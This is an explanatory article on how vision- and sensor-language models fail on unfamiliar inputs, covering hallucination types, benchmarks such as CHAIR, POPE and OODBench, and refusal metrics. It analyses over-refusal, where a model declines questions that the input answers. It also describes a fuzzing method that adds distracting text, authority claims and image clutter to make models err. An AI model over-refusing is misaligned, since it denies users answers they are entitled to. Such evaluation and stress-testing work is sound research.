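# Reliability of multimodal language models on out-of-distribution inputs: unrelated content, spurious additions and refusals to answer

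## What are these models, and what can go wrong when an input is unfamiliar?

A multimodal language model is a language model that takes images, audio or other signals as well as text, and answers in text. Researchers usually call one that takes images or video a vision-language model. A sensor-language model takes recordings such as motion, heart or sleep data, either through a dedicated encoder or as numbers written in the prompt. People use these models to caption photographs, ask questions about medical scans and find out what someone carrying a phone or wearing a watch was doing.

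No training set covers every input users will supply. A model that learned mostly from daylight photographs may receive a thermal image, a badly blurred frame, or nothing because an upload failed. It will usually produce well-formed text anyway. The text may describe something unrelated to the input, add details the input doesn't show, or contain very little information. Sometimes the model declines to answer a question even though the input contains the answer.

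### From signal to sentence

Most current models consist of an encoder, a connector (also called a projection) and a language model. *RI-Prune* (2026), a paper on trimming image data inside these models, lists these parts for two well-known open systems, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a common design in which the encoder first cuts the image into square patches of, for instance, 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then combines information across the patches, so that the vector for a piece of tyre also carries information about the bicycle around it. The projection, a small trained network, then maps the encoder's vectors into the space the language model uses for words. The system joins the resulting "visual tokens" to the vectors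 for the user's question and passes the whole sequence to the language model.

The same design works for motion data. *LLaSA* (Imran, Khan and colleagues, 2024) feeds accelerometer and gyroscope readings to a pretrained motion encoder, projects the output with one trained matrix and a simple non-linear function, and puts the result where an image model would have its visual tokens.

The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. If S is the whole input sequence and Y the answer, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability of the answer is a product:

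$$P(Y \mid S) = \prod_{i} P(y_i \mid S, y_{<i})$$

Each token depends on the input and on all the tokens already written, but the formula doesn't require S to be informative. At every step the model scores each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so there is always a next token to pick. If the vectors from the image are close to noise, the probabilities depend mainly on the question and the answer so far, and the answer has more influence as it grows. *CRoPS* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce false statements, reports that visual tokens become increasingly redundant as generation proceeds and that later words depend mainly on text. A wrong guess in the first sentence can therefore affect the second.

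A refusal is a sequence of tokens like any other, and a model produces it only if training has made it likely. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on questions with the image removed and an explicit "unknown" option added. Six of the models almost never chose that option, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time.

### The language prior

A model's language prior is what it expects from text patterns alone, before it uses the image or signal. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a green banana in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*. A model asked for the banana's colour may answer "yellow" because that is what text about bananas usually contains. They attribute this reliance on text patterns to training, since the language model inside the system has learned from far more, and more varied,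 data than is used in the later stages that teach it to use images.

Long and colleagues also looked for the prior inside the network. They ran each question with and without the image and measured the distance between the two internal states at every layer. In the early layers, the distance was about the same whether or not the question needed the image. From a certain layer on (between the 18th and 20th in Qwen2.5-VL-7B), it grew much faster for questions that needed the image. Part of this difference follows from how they sorted the questions. They counted a question as needing the image if removing the image changed the model's answer, and a changed answer implies different states near the output. The link between distance and accuracy is more informative. On a benchmark designed to expose language priors, the average distance in the later layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a rank correlation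 of 0.72 with correct answers, against 0.15 for the earlier layers.

These models do use their images. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, wrote four variants of each question for 540 images and found that open models' accuracy fell to between 1% and 9% without the image. Lan and colleagues also saw accuracy drop to near chance without an image. Yet when they deleted a random 75% of the visual tokens, two models lost only about 3% on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. The language prior may compensate for the missing tokens, but the encoder has also spread information across patches before the deletion, and a coarse view is often enough to confirm that a photograph contains a dog.

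### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution if it resembles the data a model learned from, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it doesn't. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways an input can differ from that data.

In a covariate shift the inputs look different but the correct labels follow the same rule. A classifier that learned dogs from photographs and now receives a pencil sketch of a dog faces a covariate shift, since "dog" is still the right answer. In a semantic shift the inputs show things that training did not cover. Yang and colleagues' example is a food classifier that receives a selfie. With x for the input, y for the label and Y for the set of possible labels, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, write the two conditions as follows:

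- Covariate shift: P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x).
- Semantic shift: Y_train and Y_test have no label in common.

Researchers studying covariate shift usually ask whether the model still gets the answer right. Under semantic shift, none of the answers a classifier can give is correct, so researchers ask whether it detects that the input is unfamiliar.

Motion-sensor data can show both kinds of shift. If someone who is walking moves a phone from the waist to the shin, the activity is the same but the signal changes a great deal. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, measured how easily a simple classifier could tell two sources of data apart, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Recordings by the same people with the same device at different body positions scored 0.91 on average, while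 recordings from different datasets at the same position scored 0.78. For a semantic shift, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition*, describe a system trained on walking and standing that must then recognise running. Usage varies, and Napoli and Borin would call a new set of labels a different task.

These definitions were developed for classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and they fit language models only loosely. A language model can write any word instead of choosing from a list, and developers seldom publish the training data, so outsiders cannot tell which categories are new. Lin and colleagues therefore define OOD by how weakly training is likely to have covered an object. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compares inputs with the instruction-tuning data, the examples from which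 a model learns to follow requests. Under any of these definitions, whether an input is OOD depends on the model's training, so a thermal image is OOD for a model trained on colour photographs but not for one trained on thermal images.

A model that handles labels as language can also handle a new label. In a small phone demonstration, the motion-recognition system *HALO* (2026) distinguished marching from walking and jogging from running, although its final training on the user's own movements had not included marching or jogging as labels.

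### Unfamiliar, insufficient and absent inputs

Discussions of unreliable answers often run together three situations that call for different responses.

An unfamiliar input may still contain the answer, in which case refusing to answer is a failure. In *Thermo-VL*, Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked four ordinary vision-language models yes-or-no questions about thermal images. The models answered 78% to 86% correctly, well above the 50% expected from random guessing.

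An input may also lack the evidence needed to answer the question. A thermal camera records emitted heat, so its image cannot show whether a jacket is red or blue, however much thermal data the model was trained on. Familiar inputs can have the same problem. A clear portrait that ends at the waist, for example, does not show the person's shoes. In such cases the right response is to state what is missing, because a confident answer would be a guess even if it were correct.

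A model may also receive a question about an image without the image itself, because the user forgot to attach it or the upload failed. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that models often fail to notice that the image is missing and instead describe one that does not exist. Read on its own, such a description looks just like a description of a real image, so the user needs to be told that no image came through.

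### Four kinds of response

Four kinds of response recur when an input is unfamiliar, insufficient or absent. *Unrelated content* is output about something other than the input. A *spurious addition* is a specific detail, cause or object that appears in an otherwise relevant answer but that the input does not support. *Generic filler* is text that would fit almost any input and makes no checkable claim about this one. A *non-answer* is any response that withholds an answer, whether or not it was right to do so.

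Suppose a thermal camera films a road at night. The image shows a bright human shape astride a darker bicycle frame at the kerb, with one foot on the ground. A user asks, "What is the cyclist doing?"

| Sample response | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The cyclist has stopped at the kerb, with one foot on the ground." | Good answer | The shapes in the image support every claim. |
| "A chef is arranging food on plates in a busy kitchen." | Unrelated content | The image contains no chef, food or kitchen. |
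| "The cyclist, in a yellow jacket, has stopped at the kerb because of a flat tyre." | Spurious additions | The stop is visible. The colour and the cause are not. |
| "The cyclist is engaged in an activity in an outdoor setting." | Generic filler | The sentence would fit nearly any picture of a cyclist. |
| "I cannot tell what the cyclist is doing." | Non-answer | The image does show it, so this is an over-refusal. |

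Whether the last response is right depends on the image. If the cyclist were only a few blurred, warm pixels, the model would be right to withhold an answer. An evidence-based refusal, in which the model states what the input lacks, would be more useful, such as "The figure is too small and blurred to show what the cyclist is doing." If the road were empty, the best response would be to correct the question and report that no cyclist is visible.

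Published work describes similar cases. *T-CLIP* (2026) reports that models trained on ordinary colour photographs attribute colours and textures to thermal scenes, as in the yellow jacket example, and overlook the heat patterns. For filler, Imran and colleagues contrast "The person is moving" with "Smooth gait suggests walking" as descriptions of a motion recording. Thushara and colleagues show a vision-language model describing a night scene in plausible, generic terms but missing the walkway and the railing. For unrelated content, the most drastic of the four, the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists incoherent or irrelevant continuations among the effects of covariate shift on text generation.

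Some outputs are hard to classify as either filler or spurious additions. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on thermal images, including road scenes. When one small model could not count the people in a picture, it often answered 11. When asked for the temperature of a body part, the same model and one other sometimes answered 37°C, normal human body temperature, whatever the image showed. Such stock answers belong with the spurious additions because they are checkable claims that the image does not support, and a reader may act on them, though they resemble filler in that they barely depend on the input.

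### How this relates to "hallucination"

Researchers more often use the single word "hallucination", which they define broadly. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) defines it as any inconsistency between the generated content and either the input or established world knowledge. *HalluScope* (2026) also counts contradictions of the textual context. Under these definitions, hallucinations include unrelated content, spurious additions and plain misreadings, such as reporting that the stopped cyclist is riding. Generic filler doesn't count because it is too vague to be false, and an over-refusal counts only if it includes a false statement about the image. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate by giving vaguer answers or refusing more often, without becoming more useful.

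Asadi and colleagues use "hallucination" more narrowly, for ungrounded details within a valid frame, such as an extra object in the description of a real photograph. When a model describes an image it never received, the frame itself is false, and they call the result a mirage.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data can trigger hallucinations, but not all hallucinations come from it, as Lin and colleagues state. The language prior also affects answers about familiar inputs. For example, a model may report a refrigerator that is not in an ordinary kitchen photograph because kitchens usually have one. Lan and colleagues produced this kind of error in a controlled test. They replaced an object in each photograph with an unrelated one and asked whether the original was present. Six models still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases, apparently because the rest of the scene suggested it. The swap may introduce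 a mild shift by making the scene slightly odd, but the setting around the object remained an everyday one. A count of hallucinations on unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence about the effect of unfamiliarity unless it is compared with the same model's count on similar familiar images.

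## How are wrong additions, filler and refusals counted?

To count errors in free text, researchers need a record of what the input supports and a rule for comparing the answer with that record. Collections of labelled photographs provided early records, and the oldest measures still in use count one kind of spurious addition, the mention of an object that is not in the picture.

### Invented objects

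Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs whose annotators had marked objects of 80 types. A program finds the object words in a caption, matches them to the 80 types with a list of synonyms ("player" becomes "person") and checks whether the image contains them. This gives two rates:

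$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

In the main test, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions named at least one absent object, depending on the model. For one model, the share rose from 8.4% to 11.3% on photographs that combined objects in ways the training captions had not. This is early evidence that unfamiliar inputs lead to more additions, although the two figures come from separately trained versions of the model.

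CHAIR depends heavily on how much a model writes. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked an early version of the open model LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of COCO images. The second set of captions was about 40% longer, and CHAIR_i rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. CHAIR would also find no errors in two of the bad answers about the cyclist in the thermal image. "Engaged in an activity in an outdoor setting" names no absent object, and the yellow jacket and flat tyre are not counted because jackets and tyres are not among the 80 object types. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of the labelled objects that the caption mentions, so that a model gains nothing by saying less. CHAIR is still used, for example in *Not Blind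 but Silenced* (2026), which applies it to descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

Li and colleagues created an alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a benchmark of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Each of 500 COCO photographs comes with three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. POPE has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen: at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the photograph. Models did worst on the third version, where the rest of the scene makes the absent object seem likely.

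POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall R (the share of present objects that get a "yes"):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67 even though it distinguishes the two kinds of question no better than chance. One early model did this on two of POPE's three versions, and LLaVA answered "yes" 99% of the time on the hardest. Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR because LLaVA's F1 barely changed across four phrasings of the question. This is weak evidence, because a model that nearly always answers "yes" will score close to 0.67 whatever the phrasing.

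POPE also inherits COCO's labelling mistakes. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabelled the 500 photographs and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. With the corrected labels, the model that had the best average F1 of the 17 tested fell to tenth place. The effect is larger for strong systems. *SpecLook* (2026), which describes a system that decides when a model should look more closely at an image, examined 234 answers that POPE had marked wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous and 56 were clearly wrong.

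### Comparison with a reference text

When nobody has labelled the objects, researchers often compare the output with a reference description written by a person. Word-overlap scores such as BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr use different methods to measure how many words or short phrases the two texts share. Suppose the reference for the thermal image is "The cyclist is waiting at the kerb in the dark."

| Answer | Words shared with the reference |
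|---|---|
| "A rider has stopped by the road with one foot down." | 1 of 11 ("the") |
| "The cyclist is engaged in an activity in an outdoor setting." | 4 of 11 ("the", "cyclist", "is", "in") |

The filler scores higher because it repeats the reference's subject and grammar, while the better answer uses other words for the same facts. Scores that accept synonyms or give less weight to common words narrow the gap, but they still reward resemblance to the reference whether or not the answer is informative. Imran and colleagues compared BLEU and ROUGE with grading by a GPT model for their motion-reading system.

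Word overlap can hide spurious additions too. Rohrbach and colleagues compared two captions for a photograph of a woman on the phone. The caption with an invented bench had a CIDEr score of 0.87, while the one without it had a score of 0.54. When developers trained a captioning model directly to raise its CIDEr score, the score rose from 107.6 to 117.2 (on a scale multiplied by 100), and the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

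The opposite mistake happens when the reference leaves something out. Caption writers mention what seems important to them, so if they omit a car parked behind the cyclist, a model that correctly reports the car appears to have made it up. To avoid this, Rohrbach and colleagues counted an object as present if either the COCO labels or a reference caption included it, and found that relying on only one of the two inflated the hallucination rate. Question answering has the same problem. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer may fail an exact-match test because the list of accepted answers is incomplete, so a failed match does not prove that the model hallucinated. The problem is probably worse for thermal images or motion recordings, which rarely come with several captions and a full set of labels.

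### Refusals, coverage and risk

CHAIR records no error when a model declines to describe an image, and POPE has no category for "I cannot tell". To grade refusals, researchers must first decide which questions the inputs can answer. They can then calculate two rates:

$$\text{Refusal rate on unanswerable items} = \frac{\text{unanswerable items declined}}{\text{all unanswerable items}}$$

$$\text{Over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{answerable items declined}}{\text{all answerable items}}$$

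Another pair of measures, coverage and risk, describes how often a system answers and how often those answers are wrong:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{items answered}}{\text{all items}} \qquad \text{Risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{items answered}}$$

Suppose a test has 100 questions, 70 of which can be answered from the input, and any answer to the other 30 counts as wrong. Model A answers all 100 and gets 60 right. Model B declines to answer 40, correctly in 25 cases, and gets 50 of its 60 answers right.

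| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 60% | 50% | A |
| Accuracy with credit for right refusals | 60% | 75% | B |
| Refusal rate on unanswerable items | 0% | 83.3% (25 of 30) | B |
| Over-refusal rate | 0% | 21.4% (15 of 70) | A |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% | A |
| Risk | 40% (40 of 100) | 16.7% (10 of 60) | B |

B's lead on accuracy with credit for refusals depends on the mix of questions. If both models kept the same success rates on each kind of question, B would lead only if more than about 15% of the questions were unanswerable. With 5% unanswerable, A would score 81% and B 72%. A test designer can therefore change which model wins by adding or removing unanswerable questions, which is a good reason to publish the two refusal rates separately.

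Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer and decline to answer when the score falls below a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually risk. In the usual procedure, as *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (2024) describes it, the designer sets a maximum acceptable risk and then uses a separate set of examples to find the threshold that gives the most coverage within that limit. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a curve, and a smaller area under it means fewer errors across the range.

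Higher accuracy does not guarantee a better curve. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022), one model was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than another but could answer slightly fewer questions at a risk of 1%. Faulty labels also distort the curve. Correcting POPE's labels reduced the area under the curve for one version of *SpecLook* from 3.11% to 0.78%. According to *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023), a threshold chosen for a certain risk on familiar data does not carry over to OOD data. A system tuned to 1% risk on daylight photographs may therefore have a much higher risk on thermal images.

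### Making wrong answers cost more than refusals

For this reason, the same paper also measures effective reliability, which subtracts a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points, Model A scores 60 − 40c and Model B scores 50 − 10c. B scores higher than A when c is greater than one third. At c = 1, A scores 20 and B scores 40.

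*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a way to choose the penalty. The tester picks a confidence level t above which the model should answer, and sets c = t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when p is greater than the chosen level t, so below that level a refusal scores better on average. A level of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 and 0.9 gives 9. The paper recommends stating the level in the prompt, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading effectively sets the level to zero, so a guess never scores worse than a refusal. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper give no credit for "I don't know".

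High penalties can also favour models that refuse too often. At c = 9, Model A scores −300 and Model B −40, so a model that refused all 100 questions would beat both with a score of zero. Telling the models about the penalty might change their behaviour, but reports should still give the over-refusal rate alongside a penalised score.

### Language models as judges

Word lists and exact matches cannot cover everything a model might write, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. The judge typically receives the question, the model's answer and a reference, and sometimes the image. It can accept "rider" for "cyclist" and check colours and causes, which CHAIR does not measure. Some judges give the whole answer one grade, while others split it into claims and check each one.

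To validate a judge, researchers ask people to grade a sample of the same answers and measure the agreement. Since two graders will agree fairly often by chance, they also report kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this for four measures:

| Measure | How it works | Agreement with people | Kappa |
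|---|---|---|---|
| General score (GHS) | A GPT judge grades the whole answer from 0 to 10 | 80% | 0.55 |
| Generic rate (GHR) | Text matching and a GPT judge compare the answer with listed right and wrong answers | 74% | 0.48 |
| Breakdown rate (BHR) | A program splits the answer into claims and checks each against evidence | 64% | 0.34 |
| Structured rate (SHR) | A GPT judge splits the answer into claims and grades each | 62% | 0.29 |

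The finest-grained measures matched human judgments least closely. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people judge an answer as a whole. If so, the low figures do not prove that the claim-by-claim verdicts were wrong. Even the best judge here disagreed with people on one answer in five, so a difference of two or three percentage points between models means little without a human check.

Judges also make systematic errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that they favour longer answers even when these contain errors, and that they often miss subtle inaccuracies in fluent text. Both errors favour a confident answer with one invented detail, the typical spurious addition. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the grading instructions of the WildBench benchmark may also place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. A judge that cannot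 see the image will also repeat any omission in the reference.

Zhou and colleagues did not establish whether their GPT judge favoured GPT models, which did best on the generic rate. They report the judge's agreement with people separately for LLaVA, InternVL and Gemini models, but not for any GPT model.

### Automated fuzzing

In a paper published in August 2026, Zhou and colleagues mainly wanted to automate the search for inputs that make models fail. They used fuzzing, a software-testing method in which a program repeatedly alters inputs and keeps the alterations that cause errors. Their starting material, UniHall, consists of 2,170 pairs of an image and a question, mostly adapted from existing benchmarks. The questions test descriptions of objects, handling of instructions (including questions the model should decline) and factual knowledge. Annotators supplied accepted answers and, for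 many questions, plausible wrong ones.

The fuzzer changes the text, the image or both, and is meant to leave the right answer unchanged. It can:

- surround the question with irrelevant sentences, pile up redundant conditions, or cite a supposed authority
- mention a tempting wrong answer and then deny it
- add stickers, logos or writing around the image
- supply several copies of the image, some degraded or in another visual style, and tell the model which one to use

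The average prompt became about 17 times longer. The fuzzer used two search methods to find damaging combinations. Hill climbing makes small changes to one combination and keeps those that do not lower the hallucination score. The reinforcement-learning method chooses from 1,024 combinations and tests high-scoring ones more often.

In fuzzing, the oracle is whatever determines that an output is wrong. Here it combined fixed rules, object detectors, a program that tests whether one text follows from another, and GPT judges to produce the four measures above.

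On the unaltered questions, the generic rate ranged from 26% for GPT-5.1 to 47% for a version of LLaVA. The results depended heavily on the measure. Gemini-3-Flash had a generic rate of 32%, a structured rate of 43% and a breakdown rate of 46%. GPT-5.2 did better than Gemini-3-Flash on the generic rate but worse on the other two.

Zhou and colleagues then fuzzed four models, all older than today's leading systems. The table shows the generic rate.

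| Model | Unaltered | Hill climbing | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.8% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.7% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7% | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.0% | 48.9% | 51.3% |

Every model got worse, by 9 to 19 percentage points. These failure rates were measured under attack, so they don't estimate how often users with ordinary unfamiliar images would meet an error. They also depend on an oracle that makes mistakes. The recall and F1 published for the generic rate imply a precision of about 55%, so people disagreed with nearly half of the answers the oracle flagged on that measure. The search selects for inputs that raise the hallucination score, so some of those it found may be inputs that confuse the oracle. As printed, the rule also misses errors because it clears any answer that resembles neither the accepted nor the listed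 wrong answers. A description of a chef in a kitchen could therefore pass as a clean answer about a cyclist.

The increase was also uneven. Under reinforcement learning, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 23% to 59% on object questions, hardly changed on knowledge questions, and fell from 46% to 25% on instruction questions. Most of that fall came from questions the model should have declined, where its failure rate dropped from 85.5% to 22.5%. The paper lists refusals among the abilities that fuzzing damages most, but its figures show fewer such failures for three of the four models under both search methods. Added conditions such as "answer only based on visible content" may have prompted the models to decline more often. The lenient matching rule could also explain part of the drop, since it counts a new wrong answer as clean if that answer is not on the list.

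## How much accuracy do vision-language models lose on unfamiliar images?

Measuring the effect of unfamiliarity requires both images that resemble a model's training data and images that don't. Developers seldom publish that data, so outsiders can rarely tell which images are which. Pictures of rare objects aren't a reliable substitute for unfamiliar images, because a very large collection of web images may well include them too.

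Lin and colleagues try to address this problem with a score that estimates how well training covered an object in a given picture, which they used to build their benchmark, OODBench. Oh and colleagues instead chose open models with known instruction-tuning data and changed the inputs by controlled amounts.

### Estimating familiarity with a contrastive score

Each item in OODBench pairs an image with a category of object in it. A pair counts as OOD if the object is peripheral to the scene or has an unusual form. The rationale is that models learn about images largely from captions and similar text, and people write captions about the main things in a picture. A backpack at the edge of a street scene, for example, may appear in many training photographs but in none of their captions.

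Pointwise mutual information (PMI) expresses this as a number. For an image x and a description c,

$$\text{PMI}(x,c) = \log \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)} = \log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c)}$$

PMI is high when the description is much more likely for this image than for images in general. Suppose 1% of all captions mention a bicycle, but half of the captions people would write for one photograph do. The PMI is then log 50, or about 3.9. If 0.5% of all captions mention a backpack and 1% of the captions for this photograph would, the PMI is log 2, or about 0.7.

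These probabilities are unknown, but contrastive models such as CLIP learn something close to them. In contrastive training, the model receives an image and N captions, one of which belongs to the image while the rest are random. It gives each caption a score f(x, c) and converts the scores into probabilities, with a constant τ that controls how strongly high scores dominate:

$$q(i) = \frac{\exp(f(x,c_i)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(f(x,c_k)/\tau)}$$

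The best possible guess follows from Bayes' rule. If caption i is the real one, the probability of seeing this list of captions is p(cᵢ | x) multiplied by p(cⱼ) for every other caption. Dividing by the product of all the p(cⱼ) leaves p(cᵢ | x)/p(cᵢ), so the true probability that caption i is the real one is

$$p(i) = \frac{p(c_i \mid x)/p(c_i)}{\sum_k p(c_k \mid x)/p(c_k)}$$

An ideal model would match this for every possible list, which requires exp(f/τ) to be proportional to p(c | x)/p(c). Taking logarithms gives the ideal score:

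$$f^*(x,c) = \tau\,\text{PMI}(x,c) + b(x)$$

The offset b(x) depends on the image but not on the caption, so within one image, a higher ideal score always means a higher PMI. Real models only approximate the ideal score, and Lin and colleagues expect the approximation to be least reliable where scores are low, which is where they look for OOD pairs.

They flag a pair if its score S(x, c) meets either of two conditions:

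- **Low score:** S(x, c) is below a threshold T, which they set at 0.05.
- **Ranking anomaly:** some other category scores higher for the same image, so that S(x, c) − max S(x, c′) is negative.

The derivation supports the ranking rule better than the threshold, because the offset cancels when comparing two categories for the same image but not when comparing scores from different images, as a fixed threshold does. Converting each image's scores into probabilities would remove the offset, but every object in a crowded photograph would then tend to score low. Taken literally, the ranking rule also flags every object in a photograph except the one with the top score. The threshold evidently mattered in practice, since lowering T from 0.05 to 0.005 shrank the hard set for one driving dataset from 9,882 questions to 4,274.

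Lin and colleagues used two scoring models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to reduce errors peculiar to either one. They put pairs that only one model flagged into an easy set (OOD-S) and pairs that both flagged into a hard set (OOD-H). People then checked samples of the result.

### What OODBench found

The images come from two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and LVIS, and two of driving scenes, nuScenes and Cityscapes. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 22,000 in the easy set and 18,000 in the hard set. Each pair of an image and a class yields two questions with opposite answers, "Does this image contain a [class]?" and "Does this image not contain a [class]?", so a model cannot gain by always answering "yes".

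The ten models tested date from about 2024. The table gives their accuracy.

| Model | Familiar items | Easy OOD set | Hard OOD set | Fall from familiar to hard, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.1% | 64.4% | 61.1% | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8% | 63.0% | 60.7% | 24.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9% | 69.6% | 59.1% | 31.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% | 33.2 |
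| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% | 26.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% | 21.7 |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% | 27.6 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% | 26.8 |

Eight of the ten models lost between 20 and 30 points on the hard set, and the two InternVL models lost slightly more. Most of this loss usually appeared even on the easy set. Recall also fell, from 84% to 41% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 96% to 71% for GPT-4o, which means the models often denied that an object was there when it was. In a driving system, such an error could mean missing a pedestrian.

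Accuracy varied widely between the sources included in these averages. GPT-4o scored 70.5% on the hard COCO questions but only 41.7% on those from LVIS, and Gemini scored 66.8% and 35.2% respectively. Scores can fall below 50% because a model that overlooks an object and answers consistently gets both questions about it wrong. LVIS also uses much finer categories than COCO, so a model may sometimes recognise an object but associate it with a different name.

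Part of the gap may come from how the familiar items were chosen. Lin and colleagues describe them as random pairs of images and categories, excluding the flagged pairs. If the random pairs include categories that are absent from the image, many of the familiar questions are easier, such as whether a street scene contains a giraffe.

Asking models to reason step by step had mixed effects. On the hard set, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for Gemini and InternVL2 and by 9 for InternVL2.5, made little difference for LLaVA-NeXT and the Qwen models, and lowered accuracy for the other four, including GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy on the easy, familiar items also fell, from 92% to 78%. The scoring method may be partly responsible, because a program looked for the word "yes" or "no" in each response, and a long explanation can easily contain both.

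Larger models did not consistently score higher. On the hard questions, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter version on COCO (80.6% against 77.7%), nuScenes and Cityscapes, and slightly lower on LVIS.

In a separate test, the type of question affected GPT-4o's accuracy more than the type of image did. Models had to confirm that an object was present and then count how many there were. On familiar images, GPT-4o got 95% of the presence questions right but only 48% of the counts. On the hard set, it got 76% and 36% right.

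### Unfamiliar, or merely easy to overlook?

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much an image raises the probability that a description mentions something. It is low for objects that were rare in training, but also for familiar objects that are small, half hidden or irrelevant to the scene. The contrastive score cannot distinguish these cases. Lin and colleagues offer three statistical arguments that their items are out-of-distribution.

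The most direct argument comes from an audit of the training data of 50 open models. These were chosen from a survey of 93 because they had trained on COCO and published sufficiently complete lists of their training data. The audit applied the OODBench rules to COCO's training photographs and checked whether any caption, dialogue or other annotation in each model's training data named the flagged object. For 49 of the 50 models, the upper confidence limit on the share of flagged pairs with such a mention was 5% or less. Only 27 models met a stricter limit of 2%. Based on the 5% result, the audit's estimate, with 95% confidence, is that at least 89% of comparable open models would also meet the 5% limit.

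This shows that the training text seldom names these objects in these images. The objects may still be familiar to the models, which had trained on the photographs themselves and could have learned the same categories from other pictures. The 89% figure also relies on treating the 50 models as independent, although many are different sizes or versions of the same system and probably share much of their data. Of the ten models in the main test, only the two InternVL models belong to the audited families.

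The audit used COCO's training photographs, whereas OODBench uses its validation photographs, so the second argument is that the flagged pairs from both sources are similar. Lin and colleagues compared the pairs' image features and category labels using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. The 95% confidence interval for the squared distance ran from 0.000184 to 0.000421. Random splits of the training pairs alone usually differed by up to 0.000447, so the two sources are about as similar as two halves of the same one. This justifies applying the audit's result to the COCO part of OODBench, but not to the driving scenes, and it isn't evidence that either set is unfamiliar.

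For closed models, the evidence that the flagged items are unfamiliar comes from the models' behaviour. GPT-4o and Gemini did significantly worse on these items than on the familiar ones. None of 2,000 random shuffles of the two labels produced a gap as large as the real one, so the gap is not due to chance. The declines were also similar to those of the two InternVL models, to within about 7 points for accuracy. But sufficiently difficult questions would lower the scores of all these models, whatever their training data contained.

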